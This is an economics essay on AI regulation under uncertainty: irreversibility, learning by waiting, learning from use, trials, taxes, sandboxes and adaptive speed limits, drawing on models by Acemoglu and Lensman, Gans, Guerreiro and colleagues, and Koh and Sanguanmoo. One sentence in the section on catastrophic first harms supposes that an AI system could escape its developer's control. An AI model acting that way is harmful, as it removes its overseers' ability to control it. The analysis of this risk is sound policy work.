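Irreversibility can also work against early restriction. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, observed that a society expecting to learn about climate change might want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent. But it might also want to invest less in pollution control, because it may not need the equipment and couldn't resell it. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the first a "sunk benefit" of acting now and the second a sunk cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both. Omitting the sunk benefit biases it against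 early policy, while omitting the sunk cost biases it towards early policy. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning lowered first-period emissions when controls had no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them when some of the cost was sunk.

Pindyck's own model shows how large the second effect can be. A pollutant builds up and decays slowly, and the cost to society of each unit drifts up and down at random. A government can end emissions once and for all by paying a sunk cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have it do so when the social cost per unit reaches some critical level. Under uncertainty, the government should wait until the cost is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where

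γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²],

α is the trend in the social cost, σ its volatility and r the discount rate. With no trend, a discount rate of 4% a year and volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the damage has to be twice as bad as the ordinary test requires before the government acts. At a volatility of 10% the multiple is about 1.4, and at 40% it is about 3.7. (These values are only illustrations.) More uncertainty leads to later control here, even though the pollution itself is slow to disappear.

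The result depends on what is uncertain. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, extended this kind of model to a planner who does not know whether the cost of pollution is trending up or down and learns by observing it. More random fluctuation again delayed the policy on average, but a wider gap between the two possible trends brought it forward. As time passes, the planner should also require more confidence that the trend is upward before adopting the policy. Saphores and Carr modelled uncertainty about the environment itself. They found no simple rule when this uncertainty was small, but concluded that society should cut emissions immediately when it was large enough.

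Many economists had expected the irreversibility effect to settle the case of global warming. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't be used to tell whether expected learning favours larger or smaller emissions cuts today. They derived a separate condition under which the effect does hold. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, a society that expected better information should cut emissions less today than one that did not.

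These results rule out the general claim that uncertainty plus expected learning justifies precaution. They don't show that precaution is wrong, because the cost of control has to be both large and unrecoverable to outweigh permanent damage. For an AI regulator, the size of the unrecoverable cost depends on the kind of restriction. Inspectors, secure data centres and hardware that monitors computing power would all involve some unrecoverable spending. A six-month halt to a training run would need much less equipment, although it has other costs. Kolstad similarly concluded in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* that a temporary carbon tax could do better than a permanent one because it left more flexibility.

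### If learning is slow

The two-period models assume that useful evidence arrives before the second decision. Pindyck saw little sign of this in 1998 for global warming, acid rain or species loss, where estimates of the damage kept changing but the uncertainty remained. In *Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution* (1999), David Kelly and Charles Kolstad used a model to estimate that learning how strongly greenhouse gases affect temperature could take on the order of a century, because natural year-to-year variation hides the trend.

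Counting incidents illustrates why noise slows learning so much. Suppose that serious AI incidents happen on average once a year if a hazard is small and 1.5 times a year if it is large. If the hazard is large, the evidence would typically take about 21 years to favour that conclusion by ten to one. If a large hazard instead caused two incidents a year, it would take about six years.

Slow learning weakens the case for restricting a technology in order to learn. Suppose the regulator from the earlier examples, who has a prior of 8% and cannot undo a decision to allow the system, faces ten periods instead of two. Allowing the system at once is worth 20. Restricting it until a perfect test arrives is worth 9.2 for each period that then remains, so waiting is better than allowing it at once if the test arrives within seven periods. The limit is six periods for the 70/20 test and only two for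 the 50/30 test.

All these calculations treat the arrival of information as independent of the policy, which may be wrong. Van Wijnbergen and Willems, in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to cut them, because the climate's response would help show what drives it. Increasing emissions would also be informative, but harder to reverse.

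### When evidence leads away from the truth

New technical information can also move scientific beliefs further from the right answer, which Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster (2008) called "negative learning". One of their examples is the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of how much ozone chlorofluorocarbons would eventually destroy, because they had better measurements of the chemical reactions in their models. But the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles over the poles. In 1985, British researchers reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Anyone who had postponed controls to wait for better evidence would have become less worried just before that discovery.

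Some of this is bad luck, since a noisy signal sometimes misleads people who interpret it correctly. The ozone case was worse, because the scientists' model was missing something that more data of the same kind would not have revealed. The formulas for the value of information don't account for this sort of error, because they assume the regulator is right about how reliable the evidence is. Information is guaranteed never to do harm only if that assumption holds.

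The example with damages of 4 and 36 shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a study reports which size is true, and the regulator believes it is right 90% of the time. If it reports the smaller size, the expected damage is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2, so the regulator allows the system and expects to gain 2.8. Half of the time the study will report the larger size and the regulator will restrict the system, gaining nothing, so the study seems to be worth 1.4. But if the study is no better than a coin toss, the regulator still allows the system half of the time, and the expected damage is then 20 against a benefit of 10. Following the study therefore leaves the regulator worse off by 5 on average than ignoring it and restricting the system.

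A flawed study can exaggerate a hazard as easily as understate it, so a regulator can't correct for its errors simply by being more cautious. It helps to have evidence from several methods that are unlikely to share the same mistake, and to avoid steps that depend on one estimate being right.

### Small events and heavy tails

Even accurate evidence may be about the wrong part of the problem. The sizes of some kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A simple example is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds x times the minimum size is x^(−k). A smaller k means a heavier tail.

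A hundred AI incidents can give a decent idea of ordinary losses but almost no idea of catastrophic ones. Suppose that the damage from incidents follows a power law and that someone estimates its exponent, k, to be 1.5 from 100 incidents. The 95% range for k is then roughly 1.2 to 1.8. The average incident is 6 times the minimum size if k is 1.2 and 2.25 times if k is 1.8, a difference that is tolerable for many purposes. But the chance that an incident is at least a million times the minimum size is about 4,000 times higher if k is 1.2 than if it is 1.8.

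The absence of a catastrophe is not very informative either. If k is 1.2, incidents more than 1,000 times the minimum size account for a quarter of all expected damage, but the chance of seeing even one among 100 incidents is only about 2.5%. A record of 100 incidents with none that large therefore does little to show whether such incidents are possible. This calculation also assumes that large and small incidents follow the same curve. If a catastrophe would have a different cause from everyday fraud or security breaches, the record of small incidents might contain no evidence of the risk.

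Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that limited data can by themselves produce a heavy tail. Anyone estimating the spread of outcomes from a few observations must allow that the true spread may be much larger than it looks, which gives extreme outcomes more weight than they would have if the spread were known. Under Weitzman's assumptions about utility, the expected loss from the tail has no upper limit unless the analyst sets one. William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the loss is unlimited only under special conditions, including extremely high utility losses as consumption approaches zero, but the statistical point about scarce data does not depend on that dispute.

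A regulator worried about rare, extreme damage can therefore learn a lot about AI incidents without learning anything that would change the decision. In the first example, the regulator might learn that ordinary damage is 4 rather than 5, but a small chance of damage in the thousands determines whether the average is above or below 10. Waiting for more records of small incidents would then have a downside and little benefit, whether the regulator restricted or allowed the system in the meantime.

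## Evidence that comes with time

Some evidence builds up year by year as nothing goes wrong, unlike the test results and studies in the examples so far, which arrived on a set date. If a dangerous flaw would probably have shown up by now, each year without problems makes it less likely that the flaw exists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) bases an economic model of AI regulation on this kind of learning by waiting.

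In the model, an economy's many sectors all begin with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the new technology does damage each year until it goes back to the old one, and some sectors can't go back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

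Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. While nothing happens, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The right-hand side is negative whenever there is any doubt, so the probability falls as long as there is no news. It falls fastest near 50% and more slowly as it approaches zero.

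In the paper's calibration, μ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the disaster also includes lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, the average wait is 20 years, so λ is 0.05 and the chance that the first 20 years will be quiet is 36.8%. Twenty quiet years therefore lower μ only to 0.2 × 0.368 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.368), or about 8.4%. After 40 quiet years it is 3.3%.

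### Which sectors should switch, and when

A sector should use the new technology if

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

O and N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates gₒ and gₙ. A sector produces O a year with the old technology and αN with the new one, so α measures how well the new technology suits it. The left-hand side is the extra output from using the new technology. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster happens, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is what society loses in that case, which is all the old technology's output from then on, plus the damage of δN a year, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − gₒ or ρ − gₙ, where ρ is the discount rate, adds up the future years, since a yearly amount that grows at rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) times its present size.

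Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good and suit every sector equally well (α = 1). The old one improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back (η = 0.5). Damages range evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The new technology improves by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year, based on forecasts of how much AI and other automation will add to growth.

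One example is a sector with damages of three times output and growth of 2.6%. After 20 quiet years, the new technology would add 13% to the sector's output, but the expected loss from a year's use is 44% of the old technology's yearly output, so the sector should wait. After 40 years, the gain is 27% and the expected loss is 19%, so the sector should have switched by then.

Solving the condition for δ gives the highest level of damage at which a sector should switch:

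L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(ρ − gₒ)].

With damages spread evenly from 1 to 5, the share of sectors that should be using the new technology is zero if L is below 1, (L − 1)/4 if L is between 1 and 5, and 100% if L is above 5.

| Quiet years | Probability that a disaster is coming | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
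| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) report that full adoption takes about 40 years when growth is 2.6% and almost 60 years when it is 3.8%. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, even though learning slows down, because L depends on 1/μ. A drop in μ from 4% to 2% therefore raises L much more than a drop from 20% to 18%. This pattern depends on how sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix*, they find that if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology, instead of how much damage it would do, learning tends to make adoption start fast and then slow down.

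These results run to decades largely because they assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If the average were five years, the same formula would give full adoption with 2.6% growth after about 21 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors delay adopting the new technology because the probability of a disaster is too high now, and they switch once years without a disaster have lowered it. Acemoglu and Lensman say that gradual adoption is best because it "enables greater learning", but the adoption condition includes only the present probability of a disaster, not what society will learn later. Before a disaster, a sector can drop the technology at any time, so using it this year does not limit next year's choice. A planner who expected never to learn anything more would make the same choice today, so the delay is not a case of quasi-option value.

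### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology is ahead at year 20 but well behind at year 40. Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive early on because it pulls ahead of the old one sooner. But damages are proportional to its quality, so they grow faster too. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight. With growth of 2.6%, a yearly loss that grows with the technology has a total present value of about 71 times its current size. With growth of 3.8%, the multiple is 500. A few years of delay matter little by comparison. As growth approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

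This result is fragile, because growth of 3.8% is only just below the 4% discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. The model also can't be used when growth exceeds the discount rate, because the value of the future is then infinite. The people who expect the most from AI expect growth in this range.

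The result also depends on damages growing with the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman kept damages constant, adoption was much faster at both growth rates, and faster growth led to faster adoption. They argue that many feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyber attacks, but less so for harm to students' learning, which could be just as bad with a mediocre model.

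Finally, the result holds only for large damages, a restriction missing from the abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper. Damages are small if they are less than the new technology's output. If they are half of it, even a sector that can't switch back will be better off with the new technology once it is twice as good as the old one. That takes about 39 years from the start at 3.8% growth and 116 years at 2.6%. Faster growth therefore shortens the period of regret and favours faster adoption. Some delay can still be worthwhile, to avoid being stuck with the new technology before it is good enough to make up for the damage.

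Any chance that the damage will be large lengthens the best delay, even if the average damage is small. Suppose that the new technology produces 20 a year and the old one 10, and that after a disaster the damage will be 1 a year with 90% probability and 25 a year with 10% probability. If the damage were known to equal its average, 3.4, the sector would keep the new technology, so being unable to switch back would make no difference. But if the damage is 25, switching back would save 15 a year, so being unable to switch back means an expected loss of 1.5 a year.

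### Why firms move too fast

Firms decide as the planner does, but they count only the damage they bear themselves, γ instead of δ, so they switch too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms whose own damages are the square root of the social damages. A firm that would cause damage worth four times its output, for example, bears damage worth only twice its output. With growth of 2.6%, the formula then gives 92% of sectors using the new technology after 30 quiet years, compared with a best level of 29%.

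Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms might be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last.

A tax on using the new technology before any disaster can correct both problems if the regulator sets it separately for each sector. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores,

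μλη(δ − γ)N/(ρ − gₙ).

If the firm bears half of its damages and growth is 2.6%, the tax is 71% of the new technology's output at the start, 30% after 20 quiet years and 12% after 40. In money terms, the tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than gₙ, meaning that society becomes confident faster than the technology becomes more dangerous.

Setting such taxes requires detailed knowledge of each sector. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order in which firms switch, so it gives the best result only if the sectors with the highest social damages also have the highest private damages. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" for when that condition fails. Sectors with damages below some level can use the technology freely, while the others have to wait until a fixed date. They prove that some version of this policy always improves on no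 regulation if firms bear only part of the damage. If the order in which firms switch is exactly backwards, the best single tax would make every sector wait and then let them all switch at once. A sandbox can do at least as well in that case. Combining a single tax with a sandbox is generally better than using either alone.

"Sandbox" more often means a controlled trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use it that way in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator decides whether to release an algorithm at once or to test it first and then release or withdraw it. They favour this approach over taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox doesn't require an experiment, because the evidence arrives with time.

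### When silence is not reassuring

The model assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, is equally likely to arrive in any year. For AI it may be more likely later, when systems are more capable. Suppose that the arrival rate is 1% a year for the first 20 years and 10% a year after that. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen from 20% to 17%, but the chance that it arrives in the next year has risen from 0.2% to 1.6%. The adoption condition depends on the chance for the next year, so society should cut back on the technology at that point, even though a disaster has become less likely overall.

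A disaster may also have begun without anyone noticing. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a society that pushes some quantity to untried levels. Each new level may cause a catastrophe after a random delay, so one could already be under way at any time. The best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume later, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adoption only increases until a disaster happens.

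A lack of news can even be evidence of danger. In a survey of research on experimentation, Horner and Skrzypacz contrast models in which only bad news can arrive, where people continue unless it does, with models in which only good news can arrive, where people stop unless it does. If researchers would probably have found a way to show that an AI system was safe if it were, each year without such a demonstration would make it more likely that the system was hazardous. Regulators who disagree about AI may be waiting for different kinds of news, in which case a year without any would increase their disagreement.

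### Risk neutrality, fixed risk and learning without use

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk neutral, meaning that a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 1 for certain. This matters a great deal because the damages they assume are so large. With growth of 2.6%, the planner adopts the technology everywhere after about 43 years, when the probability that a disaster is coming is still 2.8%. If it came then, half of the sectors would be stuck with average damages of three times their output. Damages would exceed total output, and the negative remainder is hard to interpret as a standard of living. A planner who cared more about losses when people were poor would weigh this outcome much more heavily and so would usually adopt the technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion has a first-order effect on the trade-off.

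Their planner also can't use a delay to make the disaster less likely or less damaging, only to learn more about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe an extension of their own model in which a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through AI safety research, so waiting provides protection as well as knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds that a pause removes the danger of moving to stronger models but not the danger from models already in use. Regulation could also increase the risk. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post on the working paper, gives the example of a regulator who pushes development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

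The model's most important assumption for policy may be that learning does not depend on use, so evidence about the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But some faults appear only in use. Keller and Rady (2015) give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which Airbus dropped from its A350 after they caused fires on Boeing's 787. If AI's harms are also discovered through use, years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety when few people are using it. Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the need to learn then generally favours faster adoption.

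## Evidence that comes only from use

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that AI's risks were real but that the only way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Gans's case for faster adoption has the same premise. Harms such as misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs are hard to assess without real deployment, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument for general readers. If so, pausing deployment would also delay evidence about these harms.

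### Gans's two-period model

Let x₁ and x₂ be the amount of AI use that a regulator allows in each of two periods, from 0 (none) to 1 (full use). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the hazard is real, a larger harm d. The hazard is real with prior probability μ, and a unit of value in the second period is worth β today. If the hazard is real, someone notices it before the second period with probability x₁, so full use is certain to reveal it. Without any use, no one can discover the hazard, unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

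If nobody notices any harm, the probability of a hazard falls to μ(1 − x₁)/(1 − μx₁). For example, a period at half of full use with no sign of harm would lower it from 8% to about 4%.

Suppose the regulator can withdraw the technology after the first period. Allowing x₁ is then worth

x₁(b − μd) + β × max[b − μd + μx₁(d − b), 0].

The first part is the expected result of the first period. The bracket is the value of full use in the second period to a regulator who will stop use if harm has appeared. The expected loss avoided by stopping is μx₁(d − b). If the bracket is negative, the regulator allows no use in the second period.

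With full use in the first period, the total is b − μd + β(1 − μ)b. This is positive if

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

With a benefit of 10, a harm of 100 and a β of 0.9, full use is worthwhile up to a prior of 17.4%, compared with 10% if nobody could learn anything. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 21%, but the payoffs give a plus.) At a prior of 12%, the regulator expects to lose 2 in the first period. But there is an 88% chance that the technology is harmless and will bring 10 in the second period, and that chance is worth 7.92 today. The expected total is 5.92, so the first-period loss is worth accepting in order to learn.

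A small trial would not help this regulator. Allowing 5% of full use leads to a loss of only 0.1, but if no harm shows up, the probability of harm falls only from 12% to 11.5%, which is still above the break-even point, so the regulator would stop anyway. Any trial below about 23% of full use is worse than none, and the best choice is always full use or nothing. The reversible case of Gans's own model therefore doesn't support the small-scale experiments he recommended instead of a pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

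Small or medium-sized trials make more sense if the regulator can't reduce use later. In that case x₂ must be at least x₁. If the regulator would expand to full use after a quiet first period, the value is

(x₁ + β)(b − μd) + βμx₁(1 − x₁)(d − b).

The last part is what learning is worth. With probability μx₁, harm shows itself in time, and the regulator saves d − b on each unit of use not yet allowed, of which there are 1 − x₁. Learning is worth nothing if x₁ is 0, because nothing comes to light, and nothing if x₁ is 1, because it is too late to act. Setting the derivative to zero gives

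best x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/[2βμ(d − b)].

With the same numbers, full use is best up to a prior of b/[d + β(d − b)], or 5.5%. Above that, partial use is best until the prior reaches about 11.8%, where the best level drops from 41% to nothing. (Gans's draft extends partial use to 14%. Up to that point a quiet first period would justify expanding, but above 11.8% the regulator does better not to start.)

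The table gives the best first-period use. Its last column assumes that a laboratory test will reveal the truth before the second period, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

| Prior | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Perfect laboratory test, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0% |
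| 8% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When use is irreversible, the need to learn from it leads an optimistic regulator to allow less use and a moderately pessimistic one to allow more. At 8%, the regulator holds back about a third of possible use. At 11%, it allows 44% of possible use, although the best choice would be to forbid the technology if the regulator could not learn from use.

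### Laboratories and imperfect signals

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which a laboratory finds a real hazard with probability λ, regardless of how much people use AI. Lab learning gives an optimistic regulator a reason to wait only if use is irreversible, as in the earlier examples of quasi-option value.

A good laboratory is better than learning from use because testing there causes no harm. At a prior of 8% with irreversible use, waiting for a perfect test is worth 8.3, while the best plan that relies on use is worth 4.6. In that case, the laboratory has to catch only about 43% of hazards to do better than use. At a prior of 12% with reversible use, it has to catch about 79%. So the case for learning by doing depends on how bad the laboratories are, and Gans suggests that improving them could be a fruitful policy.

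He expects laboratory tests to work well for drugs, medical treatments and building safety, where a product behaves similarly inside and outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI might make it harder to assess students and so reduce their motivation, but over time it might also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test would probably detect only the first effect, and a regulator who relied on it could hold back a harmless system.

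Gans's model assumes that a sign of harm is always correct, although the absence of one can be misleading. In practice, use also produces false alarms, and even full use can miss a harm that takes years to appear. If full use missed 20% of hazards during the first period, the limit for adoption in the reversible case would fall from 17.4% to 15.2%. If it missed half, the limit would fall to 12.7%. A 20% rate of false alarms would lower the limit from 17.4% to 16%. Imperfect evidence therefore weakens the case for learning by doing, as it did the case for waiting.

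The model also has only one regulator. Gans points out that countries can learn from AI adoption elsewhere, which usually means each does too little of the learning itself. A country could reasonably restrict AI and watch what happens to its neighbours, but this doesn't work if every country does it.

### Testing on some users first

Guerreiro and colleagues are more hopeful about small trials. In their model, a trial on n people produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest number of users that makes information certain and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and only a release to the whole population is certain to produce information, a trial on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of producing it, and a trial on 25% has a 50% chance.

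Use can also show that a system is harmless. In Gans's model, a small trial can only reveal a hazard, which is why it was useless to the regulator at 12%. If a trial on 1% of people instead had a 10% chance of showing whether the system was hazardous or harmless, that regulator would lose 0.02 by running it and gain information worth about 0.79.

Let N be the population and Λ the expected future benefit of the information per person, divided by the expected net harm per test user now. The best size for the trial is

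n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. For the regulator at 12%, Λ is about 4 if the information is perfect. If α is 0.1, the best trial covers 36% of the population, which is hardly a small pilot. A trial is smaller if each user is expected to do more harm or if fewer users are enough.

Developers would choose larger trials than society wants, because they bear only a small part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic about it. The usual remedy, a tax equal to the damage, can fail because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 12%, the developer puts it at 2%, and the developer will owe 100 per user if harm occurs. The regulator expects harm of 12 per user, but the developer expects to pay only 2 and, with revenue of 10 per user, releases the system to everyone. A tax set in advance can stop a harmful full release,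 because the regulator can take all the revenue. But it can't produce the right trial, because developers with different beliefs respond to the same tax with trials of different sizes. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what they believe either. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the ideal tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be one.

Their two-stage policy, a trial followed by release or withdrawal, avoids the problem by capping the number of users in the trial. The regulator calculates the cap from society's beliefs. Every developer wants at least that many users, so they all choose the cap, whatever their private beliefs.

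This works only if all developers are at least as optimistic as society. A more pessimistic developer might run a smaller trial than the regulator wants, and a limit can't make it larger. The model also assumes that the trial is reversible and that its results are public. A regulator who relied on the developer's own account of the trial would need a way to check it.

### A quota with free experimentation below it

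A developer will probably learn more than the regulator does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that learns privately about a technology while scaling it up and can't later scale it down. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst-case guarantee is the lowest expected payoff it could give society across all the ways the firm might learn.

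One paper found that the regulator can achieve the best guarantee with a fixed entry fee and a hard quota on scale. Below the quota, the firm pays no additional tax for scaling up. The regulator sets the quota at the scale that would be best for the firm and society together if nobody learned anything more.

For example, suppose society wants development to continue only if the chance of a hazard is below 10%, while the firm will continue if it is below 40%. If the firm stops on its own, the chance is at least 40%, so society wants it to stop too. The regulator avoids taxing each step because a tax could interfere with the firm's decision to stop after bad news. If the firm wants to continue, its private estimate might be 2% or 35%, but the regulator can't tell which, and the quota stops the firm in either case.

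The proof has two steps. First, the firm might learn nothing, so no rule can guarantee a better result than the best one achievable with such a firm. Second, under the quota, a firm that learns something either goes as far as a firm that learns nothing or stops earlier because of bad news, and stopping earlier in that case is better for society. A firm that learns nothing is therefore the worst case, and the quota achieves the best possible result in that case.

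Without a hard limit, the worst case can be much worse. In that case, only bad news can arrive, and it is just likely enough that its absence keeps the firm willing to continue. Suppose each increase in scale halves the chance that a dangerous technology is still undetected but triples the damage it would do. The expected damage then grows by half at each step. A firm that bears little of that damage may still continue, because each step without bad news makes it more confident that the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think such processes are natural for technologies that threaten rare, extreme harm, such as a pandemic.

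The drawback of a fixed quota is that it also stops a firm that has good evidence of safety. If the regulator is learning too, the best rule adjusts the quota based on the regulator's own evidence and never raises it because of the firm's confidence alone.

### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 paper adds learning that comes with time. In their model, the regulator limits how far the firm can scale up by each date and adjusts later limits as evidence arrives, which they call an adaptive speed limit. Applied to Gans's irreversible example with a prior of 8%, this rule would cap use at 65% in the first period and allow full use in the second only if no harm had appeared.

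The regulator sets the limit by working out what path it would follow if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and even if the regulator doesn't know exactly how much the firm cares about gains and harms. They assume only that the firm gives relatively more weight to gains than society does.

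As before, no rule can guarantee more than direct control, because the firm might know no more than the regulator. It is harder to show that society never loses by letting the firm go slower than the limit. The firm might go slower because it has had bad news, but it might also be waiting for news and giving up benefits in the meantime. Since the firm gives more weight to the benefits of scale than society does, any delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for the last period and then work backwards to the first.

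They also show that the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a clear reason to replace the rest of it later, meaning that at every point, no alternative would do at least as well for every kind of firm and better for some.

Suppose a rule charged the firm early and refunded the money as it scaled up. Once the firm had paid, the refund would encourage it to keep scaling even if its private information was bad, so the regulator would want to cancel the refund. A speed limit has no such payments below the limit, which makes it useful to governments that can't bind their successors.

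The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, but it doesn't protect against errors that arise when the regulator starts from a mistaken prior or misreads its own evidence. The model also assumes that knowledge depends on the date and the current scale, not on how long the technology has been at that scale, so a sudden jump would yield as much knowledge as a slow climb to the same point. This is wrong for harms that build up with exposure, and it leaves out one of the main practical reasons to expand slowly.

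Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they judged the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. How reassuring that record is depends on how a hazard would first appear.

### If the first visible harm is the catastrophe

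Learning by doing helps if the early harm is small enough to survive and stopping use prevents more. Suppose that the harm of 100 a period, once started, continues even if the regulator withdraws the technology, as with an engineered pathogen that is already spreading. The evidence then comes too late to help. The highest prior at which full use is worthwhile falls from 17.4% in Gans's reversible case to 10%, the same as with no learning.

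Expanding more slowly doesn't help much either. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, each period of full use has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One period without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the hazard is real from 12% to 11.5%, and four lower it to just under 10%. At a tenth of full use, reaching that level takes 41 periods. In both cases, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is about 2%. Going slower spreads the risk over more time but doesn't reduce the total use needed for the same reassurance. With such a hazard, expanding slowly helps mainly if the extra time brings better protection or other evidence, such as results from laboratory tests.

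A small trial can still lead to a large harm. If one user in a trial makes a pathogen, the outbreak is as bad as it would be if everyone had access to the model. The trial only makes it less likely that such a user has access. It may not make it less likely that a system escapes its developer's control, because a single copy could be enough.

Near misses could make staged release more informative, but only if they have the same cause as the catastrophe. Otherwise, a regulator who raises the release limit after each quiet period should do so in very small steps.

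### If the harm appears only at full scale

Some harms might not exist until almost everyone uses a technology. For example, the market can absorb the mistakes of a few banks that trade on the same AI model's advice, but if every bank did so, they might all sell at once and cause a crash. A trial at a few banks would find nothing whether or not the danger was real, so it should not change our estimate of how likely the danger is.

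It may be better never to find out whether full use is safe. Suppose the harm of 100 arises only at full use and 90% use is safe. Staying at 90% brings 9 a period, or 17.1 over two periods with discounting. Full use would add only 1 a period if it were safe. Even if the regulator could return to 90% afterwards, trying full use would be worthwhile only if the prior probability of harm were below about 1.9%.

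Nobody knows in advance where the harm begins. Scaling up in smaller steps, with time between them for harm to show, would at least limit how far society overshoots that point. If society can't scale back down, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, it has to live with whatever harm occurs at the level it has reached.

### When a small trial is informative

For faults that affect users independently, a small trial can be very informative. If a fault strikes one user in k, the chance that a trial on n users reveals it is

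1 − (1 − 1/k)^n.

Suppose a system will eventually have 100 million users, a number that ChatGPT reached in two months. If a fault strikes one user in 10,000, a trial on 30,000 people, or 0.03% of the total, has a 95% chance of finding it. If it strikes one in 100 million, a trial on 10 million people has only a 10% chance, and full release has a 63% chance. The first users provide most of the information about the more common fault, much as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, while information about the rare one grows almost in proportion to use, as in Gans's model. The value of a small trial therefore depends largely on how rare the feared fault is.

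The same arithmetic gives a reason to expand in stages. If 30,000 people use a system without a fault, faults probably affect no more than one user in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a release to 100 million people could still harm 10,000, but a release to 300,000 would harm about 30. If that release also shows no fault, the upper estimate of people harmed in the next tenfold expansion, to 3 million, is again about 30, because ten times as many people have now tested the system.

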